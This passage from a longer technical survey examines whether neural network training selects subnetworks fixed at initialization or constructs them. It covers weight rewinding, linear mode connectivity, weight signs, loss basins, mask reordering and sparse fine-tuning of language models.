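The remedy, called rewinding, was to return the remaining weights to their values from slightly later in training. Researchers first train the dense network for $k$ steps and save its weights, $\theta_k$. They then train and prune in rounds as before, but end each round by resetting the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_k$ instead of $\theta_0$.

The result is the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_k$, and setting $k = 0$ gives the original experiment. Frankle and colleagues call the subnetwork "matching" if it trains to the dense network's accuracy. They keep the term "winning ticket" for $k = 0$, because at any later step the weights are no longer a random draw.

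The same four researchers had introduced rewinding in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). On ImageNet, rewinding to a point 4.4 percent of the way through training gave a ResNet-50 subnetwork with 30 percent of the weights and no loss of accuracy. Inception-v3 also kept its accuracy with 30 percent of its weights when rewound to 3.5 percent of the way through. Squeezenet, which is designed to be small, had to be rewound to 6.6 percent and kept half its weights. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that rewinding also produced matching subnetworks in transformers, and *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) still describes it as necessary for networks of even modest size.

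### Whether two copies end in the same place

To find out why a short period of training helps, Frankle and colleagues developed a test called instability analysis. Two runs of SGD from the same weights usually differ, because each run draws its training examples in a different random order and alters them at random, for example by cropping or flipping images. This randomness is called SGD noise. The test measures how much it affects the outcome:

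1. Train a network for $k$ steps and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end under different SGD noise, which gives final weights $W^1$ and $W^2$.
3. Blend the two sets of weights in 30 different proportions and measure the error of each blend.

The instability of the network at step $k$ is the highest error among the blends minus the average error of the two copies:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\ \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W^1+(1-\alpha)W^2\big)\ -\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W^1)+\mathcal{E}(W^2)\big)$$

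Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the error, and as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move along the straight line from $W^2$ to $W^1$. If error doesn't rise along the line, the two trained networks have linear mode connectivity, and the network at step $k$ is stable. Frankle and colleagues treat any rise of less than two percentage points as zero.

A toy network shows how two perfect solutions can have a bad one between them. Suppose the network must return $3x$ for positive $x$ and has two useful neurons, A and C, which both start with a positive incoming weight. After training, one copy has weights of 1.5 and 2 on the route through A and zeros on the route through C, and the other copy has the reverse. Each returns exactly $3x$. Averaging their weights gives 0.75 and 1 on both routes, so each route contributes $0.75x$ and the output is only $1.5x$. Suppose instead that both copies use A, one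 with weights of 1.5 and 2 and the other with 1.6 and 1.875. The averaged network then returns about $3.003x$, so error barely rises.

### When networks become stable

At initialization, only LeNet was stable. In every other dense network, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. All the networks later became stable, as did the subnetworks that Frankle and colleagues found by pruning and rewinding.

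| Network | Dense network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Copies made later have fewer epochs (passes through the training data) in which to drift apart, and that alone could have produced this pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, and the results did not change.

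The pruned subnetworks became matching and stable at almost the same rewinding point. Those that were matching from initialization, such as LeNet's, were also stable from initialization. Subnetworks with random masks or new weights were neither stable nor matching at any rewinding point, except in LeNet, where they were nearly stable but still less accurate than the dense network. Stability therefore doesn't guarantee that a subnetwork will match, and it isn't always necessary for full accuracy, since the dense networks reach it from an unstable start. The link holds for very sparse networks, and later studies such as *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) use stability as a standard tool for analysing them.

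These results count against the simplest version of the selection view. If the initial weights had already determined which subnetwork would win, the two copies should have reached the same solution regardless of the order of their training examples. The results are still compatible with a weaker version, in which the initial weights supply several good candidates and SGD noise helps determine which one wins. The toy network with neurons A and C fits this version if each copy develops a different route. But the weaker version doesn't yet explain why pruned subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 gain nothing from their original initial values.

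### Three ranges of sparsity

Studies of lottery tickets had reached conflicting results partly because they removed different shares of the weights. Frankle and colleagues found three ranges of this share in ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

| Which subnetworks match the dense network | ResNet-20, weights remaining | VGG-16, weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Even those with random masks | more than 80% | more than 16.8% |
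| Only those that IMP finds, with rewinding where necessary | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| None | less than 13.4% | less than 1.2% |

Zhuang Liu and colleagues could keep 20 percent of VGG-19's weights and restart training from new random values. The first range would explain this, since 20 percent falls within that range for VGG-16, a similar network.

Lucky starting values can matter only in the middle range. Within that range, subnetworks become stable and matching together only in the sparser part, where 51.2 to 13.4 percent of the weights remain in ResNet-20 and 6.9 to 1.5 percent in VGG-16. In the last range no subnetwork matches, but rewinding to a stable point still reduces the error.

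### What the first few hundred steps supply

If the useful weights appear between initialization and step 500, experiments should reveal what changes in that time. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) changed the weights of pruned ResNet-20 subnetworks at the rewinding point in various ways and then trained them. Rewinding to step 500 was enough for a subnetwork with 16.8 percent of the weights to match the dense network, and rewinding to a step after 2,000 brought almost no further gain.

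Over the first 500 steps, changes in the sizes of the weights mattered more than changes in their signs. Sizes from step 500 combined with signs from initialization did substantially better than the initial weights, though not as well as the full set of weights from step 500. Signs from step 500 combined with the initial sizes did no better than the initial weights. By step 2,000 the signs mattered about as much as the sizes.

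Another possibility was that early training gives each layer a better mix of large and small weights, which a program could imitate without training. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos tested this by shuffling the weights within each layer. This preserved the mix but removed the advantage over initialization. Adding random noise to the weights did less harm, as long as the noise was no larger than about 0.5 to 1 times the spread of the initial weights. They conclude that attempts to reach the rewinding point without training are unlikely to succeed.

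This is the most direct evidence for the view that training must first construct the weights. The early phase of training helps by giving specific connections specific values, and no simple adjustment of the random initialization reproduces that benefit.

They then tried replacing the early phase of normal training with other tasks.

| Early training of the dense network | Length | Trainable sparse subnetworks afterwards? |
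|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 1.25 epochs | yes |
| Normal images, random labels | up to 10 epochs | no better than initialization |
| Blurred images, correct labels | 40 epochs | yes |
| Rotated images; the task is to name the rotation | 40 epochs | yes |
| Blurred and rotated images | every length tried | no, but yes in VGG-13 |

The network can therefore get what it needs from early training on images without their labels, though this takes 32 times as long. Misleading labels prevent this. The early training also has to happen in the dense network. When Frankle, Schwab and Morcos pruned first and then trained the sparse subnetwork to recognize rotations, the subnetwork gained nothing.

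Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) found in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* that the early phase needs surprisingly little data. It took 400 of the 62,400 training steps for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 800 steps for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they cut the CIFAR-100 phase to 400 steps, training on the full dataset wasn't enough to produce matching subnetworks. Training on a random 4.1 percent of the images for the same 400 steps did at least as well. That subset had about 2,050 images, each used about 25 times.

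The easiest images did better still. Paul and colleagues ranked images by the size of a network's errors on them early in training:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|p(\theta_t,x)-y\big\|_2$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes and $y$ is a list with a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. The average is over several networks trained from different initial weights. With only low-scoring images, half the usual number of steps was enough. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring images were little better than no early training at all. When half the images received random labels, training on all of them was no better than starting from initialization, but training on the easiest images still worked because the ranking filtered out most of the wrong labels.

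### Whether a short phase is a minor one

ResNet-20 learns very fast at the start of training, which weakens one possible defense of the selection view, that 400 steps out of 62,400 are too few to build much and most of what matters must already be there. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found that after 400 steps the network classified 55 percent of test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 91.5 percent at the end of training. More than half of the total improvement came in those 400 steps. The weights also change fastest in the first ten steps, when many of them switch sign. ResNet-50 trains on more than six million images in the five epochs before its subnetworks become stable.

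The data experiments give the reply some support, because a phase that needs only a few thousand easy images probably doesn't supply detailed knowledge of the task. Paul and colleagues also compared different ways of doing early training. They found that the rise in error between two trained copies was a better guide to how well the subnetworks would do than the dense network's accuracy at the rewinding point. Where the weights are after the early phase may therefore matter more than what the network has learned by then.

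### Gentler training brings tickets back

Tickets at initialization work again when the first training steps are small. At a learning rate of 0.01, in the lower half of Zhuang Liu and colleagues' table, a ResNet-50 ticket with 20 percent of its weights was 1.2 points more accurate with its initial weights than with new random ones. But the dense network was 2.4 points less accurate at 0.01 than at 0.1, and the ticket at 0.01 was less accurate than a network with new random weights at 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the final weights close to the initial ones, which would explain why the initial values still matter.

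For ResNets, then, gentle training restores tickets partly by making the dense network easier to match. VGG-16 gives stronger evidence that a large network's initial values can matter a good deal, even when the dense network trains to nearly its normal accuracy. Frankle and colleagues raised its learning rate gradually to 0.1 over 30,000 of 63,000 steps, and the dense network reached 93.4 percent accuracy, only 0.3 points below normal training. A ticket with 1.5 percent of the weights reached 93.2 percent when trained from its original initial values, but the same mask with new initial values reached only 90.7 percent.

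Gentle training also made the subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stable from initialization. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes more generally that low learning rates and large batches counteract SGD noise. But Frankle and Carbin found tickets in the small convolutional networks of their original experiments at nearly every learning rate they tried with Adam, so the difficulty of finding tickets mainly affects deeper networks.

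These results suggest that large networks can contain trainable sparse subnetworks at initialization. But they don't show that normal training uses them, because at the normal learning rate the first steps destroy any advantage the initial values gave.

### Rare Gems

IMP may also have failed because it looked for masks in the wrong way. Sreenivasan, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Gems*, searched for subnetworks that work before training and then improve with it. Their method, Gem-Miner, resembles edge-popup, but its scores run from 0 to 1 and it keeps every weight that scores above 0.5. A penalty on high scores encourages sparsity, and a limit on the share of weights remaining falls steadily during the search:

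$$\text{limit after } j \text{ epochs}=e^{-cj},\qquad c=\frac{\ln(1/\kappa)}{E}$$

where $\kappa$ is the target share and $E$ is the length of the search. For a target of 1.4 percent after 150 epochs, the limit is about 12 percent at the halfway point. Edge-popup instead imposes the final share in every layer from the beginning, which Sreenivasan and colleagues suspect is why its subnetworks respond badly to further training.

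Gem-Miner found subnetworks of VGG-16 that kept 1.4 percent of the weights and were more than 90 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 before any weight had changed. ResNet-20 subnetworks that kept the same share of weights had the following accuracies after training.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mask with carefully chosen sparsity in each layer | 69.9% |
| IMP with rewinding | 74.5% |
| Gem-Miner | 77.9% |
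| Gem-Miner with a search as long as IMP's | 79.5% |
| Pruning that keeps the trained weights | 80.2% |

The initial values mattered too. In a slightly larger subnetwork that kept 3.7 percent of the weights, accuracy was 83.4 percent with the original initial weights and 78.6 percent with new ones. Shuffling the mask within each layer lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Gem-Miner therefore finds particular combinations of mask and initial weights that train better than random ones. IMP failed to do this at initialization in a standard ResNet-20.

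But none of these ResNet-20 subnetworks is matching, because the dense network reaches about 92 percent accuracy. Sreenivasan and colleagues mostly compare Gem-Miner with other pruning methods, and its advantage over IMP is clearest where so few weights remain that no known subnetwork matches. With 20 or 50 percent of the weights remaining, Gem-Miner sometimes did worse than IMP. It was also sensitive to its settings, which Sreenivasan and colleagues sometimes had to choose separately for each sparsity level.

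Sreenivasan and colleagues report an experiment in their appendix that may be stronger evidence against the construction view, because it uses IMP itself. They trained ResNet-20 for only 8 epochs before each round of pruning, instead of 160, and reset the weights to their initial values each time. At high sparsity, the resulting subnetworks did as well as those from full-length IMP with rewinding. Some of the earlier failures at initialization may therefore have come from masks that suited the weights late in training rather than the initial weights. In this experiment too, the subnetworks at these sparsities performed worse than the dense network.

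### Language models start from trained weights

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text, then adapted to particular tasks in a shorter stage called fine-tuning. *SliceFine* (2025) recounts that in 2020, Chen and colleagues and Prasanna and colleagues each reported winning tickets in BERT, an early transformer language model. But the term's meaning had changed. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026), which applies the method to Bengali, defines $\theta_0$ as BERT's pretrained weights, so a "winning ticket" there is a subnetwork that fine-tunes well from weights that have already been trained extensively. By the standard of the original hypothesis, this is rewinding to a very late step.

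More recently, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models. The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the model, and different runs changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changes far more weights, leaving only about 5 to 15 percent unchanged, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025).

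Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that a model contains many subnetworks that can learn from rewards, despite the overlap between runs. They chose 1 percent of a model's weights at random and let reinforcement learning change only those. With 20 random choices, nearly all the models did at least as well as a model in which every weight could change, although any two choices shared almost no weights. The result held for mathematics problems and an alphabetical sorting task, in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Performance stayed close to that of full fine-tuning even with 0.05 percent of the weights but fell sharply at 0.01 percent.

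These random subsets are not subnetworks in the sense of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The other 99 percent of the weights stay frozen at their pretrained values and are still used in every computation, whereas a ticket has to work without the weights its mask removes. Reinforcement learning may well change certain weights more than others when all of them are trainable, but it can also work without changing those particular weights.

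Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, come closer to pure selection. They add small random numbers to all the weights of a pretrained model and check whether it has improved at some task. They define the density of solutions as the probability that it improves by at least $g$:

$$\delta(g)=\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+g\,\big]$$

where $s$ is the model's score, $\theta$ its pretrained weights and $\epsilon$ the random change. In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, this density rose with size, up to the largest model they tested, with 32 billion weights. Most of the altered models were specialists, better at one task and worse at others.

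Gan and Isola then turned this into a fine-tuning method that uses no gradients. It generates several thousand altered models, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and chooses each new answer by a vote among them. With equal computation for training, it mostly matched or beat standard methods on models of up to 8 billion weights. However, the vote requires 50 times as much computation for each answer, and standard methods also improve with voting.

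The search finds fewer new abilities than the gains suggest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-weight model reached 86.7 percent. Of that, 19.0 points came from answers that had been correct but wrongly formatted, and 12.3 from problems the original model had got wrong. The search also fails to find some abilities. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated it with 300 random changes per noise level and found improved versions of 12 of 18 language models for GSM8K, but no improved version of any model for the three behaviours that required the most precise weights.

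Random search can count as selection in the strict sense, because it generates variants without regard to the task and uses the data only to choose among them. But the variants are all near weights that pretraining produced. When Gan and Isola applied the same method to models without pretraining, performance stayed near zero at every size. They consider their results compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis, with good starting points rare among random weights and abundant around pretrained ones. This fits a sequence in which training first builds a repertoire of variants and fine-tuning then selects from it. Evidence of selection during fine-tuning therefore does not support the claim that training selects from a repertoire fixed at initialization.

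A small experiment in the same paper shows how the repertoire depends on earlier training. Gan and Isola made 1,000 random changes to the weights of a simple network designed to continue curves. When the network was untrained, the changes had almost no effect on its predictions. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted lines almost perfectly, and the changes brought no further improvement. After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the altered networks produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a given line better than the original network's prediction.

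## Signs, basins and directions: the case that something looser is inherited

A network whose subnetworks only work after some training could still depend a lot on its random initialization. The initialization might determine which weights are positive, which region of solutions training ends in, or which functions training can combine. None of these is a subnetwork that could already do the task, and the evidence for each is different.

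### Keeping the sign and changing the size

Winning tickets usually lose their advantage when new random weights replace the original ones. To find out which part of the original values matters, Zhou and colleagues took tickets from a small fully connected network and three small convolutional networks and replaced the surviving weights in three ways. They drew new values, shuffled the old values within each layer, or gave all the weights in a layer the same size, with only the sign differing. None of the resulting networks trained as well as the original tickets. But all three methods worked better when each weight kept its original sign, and the equal-size version then did about as well as the original tickets.

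Zhou and colleagues conclude that SGD works well from almost any starting point with the right signs but has trouble pushing a weight across zero. In the toy network of four weights, neuron A has an incoming weight of 0.9 and could learn to return $3x$ for positive $x$. It could also learn this from a weight of 0.2 or 2, but not from −0.9.

Training would count as selecting signs if it mostly strengthened weights whose initial signs suited the task and let the others shrink until pruning removed them. The surviving weights would then have kept their initial signs far more often than chance. If many of them had changed sign, training would count as building the signs instead. The small networks fit the first description fairly well, but ResNet-20 does not, since Frankle, Schwab and Morcos found that signs from early training didn't help it without the matching magnitudes.

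*Find A Winning Sign* attributes that failure to the normalization layers, which rescale and shift the signals inside a network. Their scaling values start at 1 and almost always stay positive, and their shifts start at 0, so copying signs passes on almost nothing about them. The experiments used learning rate rewinding, a variant of IMP in which the weights keep their trained values between rounds and only the learning rate schedule restarts. The researchers recorded the result as a signed mask, with −1, 0 or +1 for each weight, and gave the surviving weights new random sizes. On CIFAR-100, the signs helped little if the normalization values were also reset, but if the trained normalization values were kept, the networks did about as well as the pruned network that supplied the signs.

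The researchers then removed the need for trained normalization values. At every training step, they blended the current values with the initial ones in random proportions, which pushed the network towards weights that work with either set. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Weights remaining | Dense network | Pruned network | New random sizes with the pruned network's signed mask |
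|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.26 | 74.48 | 74.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.26 | 73.63 | 73.65 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21% | 69.42 | 66.17 | 66.02 |
| MLP-Mixer | 11% | 59.57 | 58.77 | 58.62 |

Signed masks from ordinary learning rate rewinding gave results 1.5 to 2 points lower. A mask and a list of signs can therefore contain nearly everything a sparse network needs to reach a pruned network's accuracy, whatever random sizes its weights start with. But these signs came from a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were already there at initialization.

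### Where the right signs come from

In *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025), Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues compared the weights' signs before and after training. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with three methods (AC/DC, RiGL and STR) that make the network sparse during training, leaving 10 percent of its weights. They then trained new sparse networks with the learned masks, starting from different parts of what the first networks had learned. The table gives percentage accuracy.

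| Starting values | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, for comparison | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

The learned signs recovered all of the accuracy, while the learned sizes alone recovered almost none. But about half of the final signs differed from the initial ones, as would be expected by chance, and most of the changes came in the first ten epochs. So these networks learned the signs that matter early in training rather than inheriting them from initialization.

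The toy network can show why this may require a dense network. Its neuron B has an incoming weight of −0.6 from $x$ and an outgoing weight of 0.8, and it can't learn to return $3x$ because positive inputs leave it silent. Now remove neuron A, so that B has to do the task alone, and give B a second input $z$, with a weight of 0.7. When $x$ and $z$ are both 1, B outputs 0.1 and the network outputs 0.08 instead of 3. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.3, the weight from $x$ becomes

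$$-0.6 - 0.3\times(0.08-3)\times 0.8\times 1 \approx 0.10$$

The weight has changed sign in a single step, because the second input kept the neuron active. Pruning can later remove the connection from $z$ and leave a useful one from $x$. If a mask had removed the connection from $z$ before training, the sign would have stayed wrong. Razied argues that pruned weights were not catalysts because tickets train well without them, but that argument fails in cases like this one.

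Gadhikar and colleagues also helped sparse networks change the signs of their weights by writing each weight as the product of two numbers. This improved sparse training, but the networks remained less accurate than those that had started dense. The researchers proved that no rewriting of the weights can fully replace what early dense training does to the signs.

### Signs that persist without being useful

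In transformers, most weights keep their initial signs. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, trained a transformer language model from scratch and measured the share of weights whose signs differed from initialization. This share rose early in training but stayed well below 50 percent.

They explain this by the fact that a weight must pass close to zero to change sign, since single training steps are small. Let $K$ be the number of times a weight moves from well on one side of zero to well on the other. If $h$ is the chance that it ever comes close to zero after starting out, and $g$ limits the chance that it comes back after moving away again, then

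$$\Pr[K\ge k]\ \le\ h\,g^{\,k-1}$$

apart from a small allowance for unusually large steps. With $h=0.2$ and $g=0.1$, at most 20 percent of weights would change sign once and at most 2 percent twice. In models with about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, the estimates of both $h$ and $g$ fell steadily with size.

This seems to conflict with the ResNet-50 result, but the two studies trained different kinds of network in different ways. Methods that make a network sparse push many weights towards zero, where signs change easily, and this may account for part of the difference.

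The persistence of a sign is weak evidence of selection, because a sign can persist without being useful. Sakai and Ichikawa ran a related test in a small transformer trained to predict the next character. Before training, they replaced the random signs with a highly regular pattern, generated from two thin random matrices without reference to the task. They also started all weights some distance from zero and penalized them for moving back toward it. With strong enough settings, only about one sign in a thousand changed per step, and perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next character, rose by about one point. Milder settings also greatly reduced the changes, with little harm to performance. Training can evidently make inherited signs useful by fitting the sizes of the weights to them, even when nobody chose the signs for the task.

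### Tickets relearn an earlier solution

The starting weights might also determine which basin training ends in, meaning a region of weight settings with low loss and no barriers between them. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) came to this idea after finding that tickets' gradients were as poor at the start of training as those of ordinary sparse networks. This ruled out their earlier suspicion that tickets train well because their gradients are large, so that each step reduces the loss a lot.

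They then compared each ticket with the pruned network its mask came from. They used a LeNet5 with 5 percent of its weights remaining, trained on MNIST from its original initialization, and a ResNet-50 with 20 percent remaining, trained on ImageNet from weights rewound to step 2,000. As a control, they trained networks with the same masks from new random weights.

The LeNet5 ticket began 13.61 units from the pruned network in weight space, compared with 17.46 for a control with new random weights. After training, the tickets were less than a third as far from the pruned network as the controls were. For ResNet-50, the final distances were 39.35 for the ticket and 215.98 for the control. Loss did not rise along the straight line from the trained ticket to the pruned network, but it did along the line from the trained control, so only the ticket ended in the same basin as the pruned network.

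Evci and colleagues also measured how often the networks classified the same test image differently, and how much combining five networks' predictions improved accuracy.

| Network | Starting point | One network's accuracy | Five combined | Disagreement with each other | Disagreement with the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | Ticket | 98.52% | 98.58% | 0.43% | 0.89% |
| LeNet5 | Same mask, new weights | 97.04% | 98.00% | 3.16% | 2.78% |
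| LeNet5 | Separately trained and pruned | 98.30% | 99.07% | 2.14% | 1.97% |
| ResNet-50 | Ticket | 75.73% | 76.27% | 8.94% | 9.41% |
| ResNet-50 | Same mask, new weights | 71.16% | 74.05% | 20.39% | 20.33% |
| ResNet-50 | Separately trained and pruned | 75.65% | 77.80% | 16.20% | 16.23% |

Combining networks helps when they make different mistakes, so the small gains from combining tickets suggest that they learn much the same function. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution. The control with new weights exaggerates the effect, because less accurate networks disagree more. The separately pruned networks are a fairer comparison because they are about as accurate as the tickets. By that standard, LeNet5 tickets come close to reproducing the pruned network, while ResNet-50 tickets still differ from it more than half as often as an unrelated network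 does.

The tickets' similarity comes from combining a mask and a start from the same earlier training run. A shared random start is not enough by itself, since the five LeNet5 controls in the table all started from the same new weights and still disagreed with each other about seven times as often as the tickets did. A ticket's success is therefore partly a repeat of the earlier run's success, which makes it weaker evidence that the initial weights were good.

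A basin would count as selected at initialization if every training run from the same random weights ended in it. Frankle and colleagues found that this is true of LeNet but not of larger dense networks, where the order of the examples early in training also affects which basin the network reaches. Later training still determines the particular solution within that basin.

### A mask as a slice through weight space

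Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked what a mask made at the end of training contributes when researchers apply it near the beginning. Their answer is that the mask confines training to a flat slice of weight space, on which every removed weight is zero. If a network had only three weights, they could be the coordinates of a point in a room, and removing the weight that gives the height would confine the network to the floor.

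Around a trained network lies a region of other weight settings that have equally low error and no barrier on the straight line to it. According to Paul and colleagues, a successful round of IMP at high sparsity works as follows:

1. Training ends at a solution inside the region.
2. Pruning the smallest weights moves the network onto a slice with fewer dimensions. The network often lands outside the region, so its error rises.
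3. The slice still passes through the region elsewhere.
4. After rewinding, SGD trains within the slice and ends where it meets the region.

The tests used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rewound to step 5,000, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewound to step 2,000. At high sparsity, solutions from successive rounds were linearly connected as long as both were matching, and a barrier appeared where matching failed. Rewinding to initialization produced neither matching nor connected solutions.

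The last step works only if SGD reliably finds the region from its starting point. Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in a random direction, as far as the next mask would have moved them, and retrained the network. Wherever IMP produced matching subnetworks, the moved network still ended in the same region. So the mask only has to define a slice of weight space that intersects a region SGD already reaches from the rewound weights, rather than contain a solution itself.

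The same picture explains why pruning in several rounds works better than pruning all at once. Suppose the region is shaped like a stretched ball with radii $r_1, r_2, \dots$, one for each of the network's $D$ remaining dimensions, and that pruning leaves the network a distance $R$ from its centre. A random slice will probably meet the region if it has more than about

$$d^*=D-\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{R^2+r_i^2}$$

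dimensions. A direction in which the region extends three times as far as $R$ adds 0.9 to the sum, and one in which it extends a third as far adds only 0.1. The sum therefore roughly counts the directions in which the weights can change a lot without harm, and about that many weights can go in one round. As networks become sparser, the region narrows and fewer weights can go each time. The formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could go slightly further because small weights tended to lie along the wider directions.

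Researchers disagree on how well connected these solutions are. Paul and colleagues found a barrier on ImageNet between the first matching solutions and the sparsest. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* reports only a small barrier between a dense solution and a ticket with 10 percent of the weights, measured after rescaling the neuron outputs in each averaged network. The rescaling is needed because averaging two networks' weights tends to make those outputs vary too little, but it also means that the low-error path no longer consists of plain averages.

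*Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) measured training loss instead of test error, because training loss is what SGD reduces. In ResNet-20, it found barriers even between the solutions of successive pruning rounds, although all of them lay in one connected low-loss region. Training the same mask from new random weights led to a solution outside that region.

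Saleem and colleagues also measured the low-loss region around each sparse solution. In the previous round's larger network, this region is smaller than the one around the previous solution, but after pruning it is larger. In the tenth round, its average radius after pruning was 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the earlier solution. They conclude that pruning exposes solutions that SGD would almost never reach in the larger network. If so, training the dense network led close to the sparse solution but had not already selected it.

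### Carrying a mask to a new random start

If a mask fits a particular region, it should work with new random weights once it is adjusted for the region they lead to. Such regions can differ in the order of their neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves many weights to new positions.

In the toy network, the useful mask keeps the route through the first neuron, A. Redrawing the initial weights might make A's incoming weight negative and the second neuron's positive. The old mask would then keep the useless neuron, but swapping the mask's entries for the two neurons would keep the useful one.

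The researchers behind *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* applied this idea to full-sized networks. They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different initial weights, and found a mask for A with IMP. Then they paired up the neurons in each layer $l$ by solving

$$\pi_l=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \big\|Z_l^{B}-\pi Z_l^{A}\big\|$$

where $Z_l^A$ and $Z_l^B$ list the neurons' outputs on the training examples and $\pi$ reorders the neurons of A. Finally, they reordered A's mask in the same way, applied it to B's weights from early in training, and trained the result. With 10 percent of the weights remaining, the accuracies were as follows.

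| Network | Dense network | A's ticket | B with reordered mask | B with unchanged mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 92.76% | 91.15% | 89.38% | 88.68% |
| ResNet-20, four times wider (CIFAR-100) | 78.37% | 75.35% | 72.48% | 71.05% |

Reordering closed about 30 percent of the gap between the unchanged mask and the ticket. The gap shrank further in wider networks, whose neurons are easier to pair. On ImageNet, reordering gained nearly two points at high sparsity but left the networks well short of the ticket. Much of the remaining gap may come from poor pairing, because the algorithm finds only an approximate solution.

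The reordered masks also led to more varied solutions. On CIFAR-10, five networks trained with them disagreed with each other on 10.7 percent of images, compared with 3.5 percent for five tickets. Each network was less accurate than a ticket, but their combined predictions were slightly more accurate, at 91.75 percent versus 91.43. On CIFAR-100, the combined accuracies were 77.85 and 75.99 percent. A mask can thus carry over a useful pattern of connections without making the new network relearn the old solution.

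This supports the intermediate view more than the selection view. The pairing came from training B as a dense network, so the method doesn't predict the result of B's training from its random weights. Neither A's ticket nor the reordered mask did well when applied at initialization, and both did better when the weights had already been trained somewhat.

### Functions fixed at the start

The loosest proposal drops subnetworks altogether. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that the tickets in a large network are the functions it can reach by small changes to its initial weights $w_0$. If the weights $w$ stay close to $w_0$ throughout training, the output is approximately

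$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$ contains one function of the input for each weight, describing how the output changes when that weight increases slightly. Initialization fixes these functions, and training only sets how much of each to add. The set of all such combinations is called the tangent space.

For the route through neuron A in the toy network, with weights 0.9 and 1.1, the two functions are $1.1x$ and $0.9x$ for positive $x$. The route outputs $0.99x$, so it needs another $2.01x$ to return $3x$. According to the linear formula, the smallest change that achieves this adds about 1.09 to the first weight and 0.90 to the second. But the real network would then return $3.98x$, because its output depends on the product of the two weights.

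Suppose the network has 100 identical routes and its output must again rise by $2.01x$. Each weight has to change only a hundredth as much, and the formula's error falls from $0.98x$ to about $0.01x$. This is the basic reason to expect each weight to move little in a very wide network, where the change is spread over many weights.

Each training example gives one equation that the changes to the weights must satisfy. A network with many more weights than examples usually has many solutions. Wentworth suggests that SGD discards the functions that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random. He cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that related models explain most of the good performance of large networks. He says he isn't confident enough in the idea to bet against an expert.

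One commenter objected that the first gradient mostly reflects what is common in the data. With 100 examples of one kind and one of another, it points mainly towards solving the first kind. Wentworth replied that the theory doesn't reduce training to one gradient step, because gradient descent may need many steps to solve the equations even if the functions it combines never change.

On this account, the functions in the gradient are inherited, and training determines the amount of each. Calling this selection stretches the word, because the amounts can vary continuously. Ordinary linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed inputs to data, would be selection in the same sense. Training would count as construction if it changed the functions themselves, so that the network ended up combining functions that were unavailable at the start.

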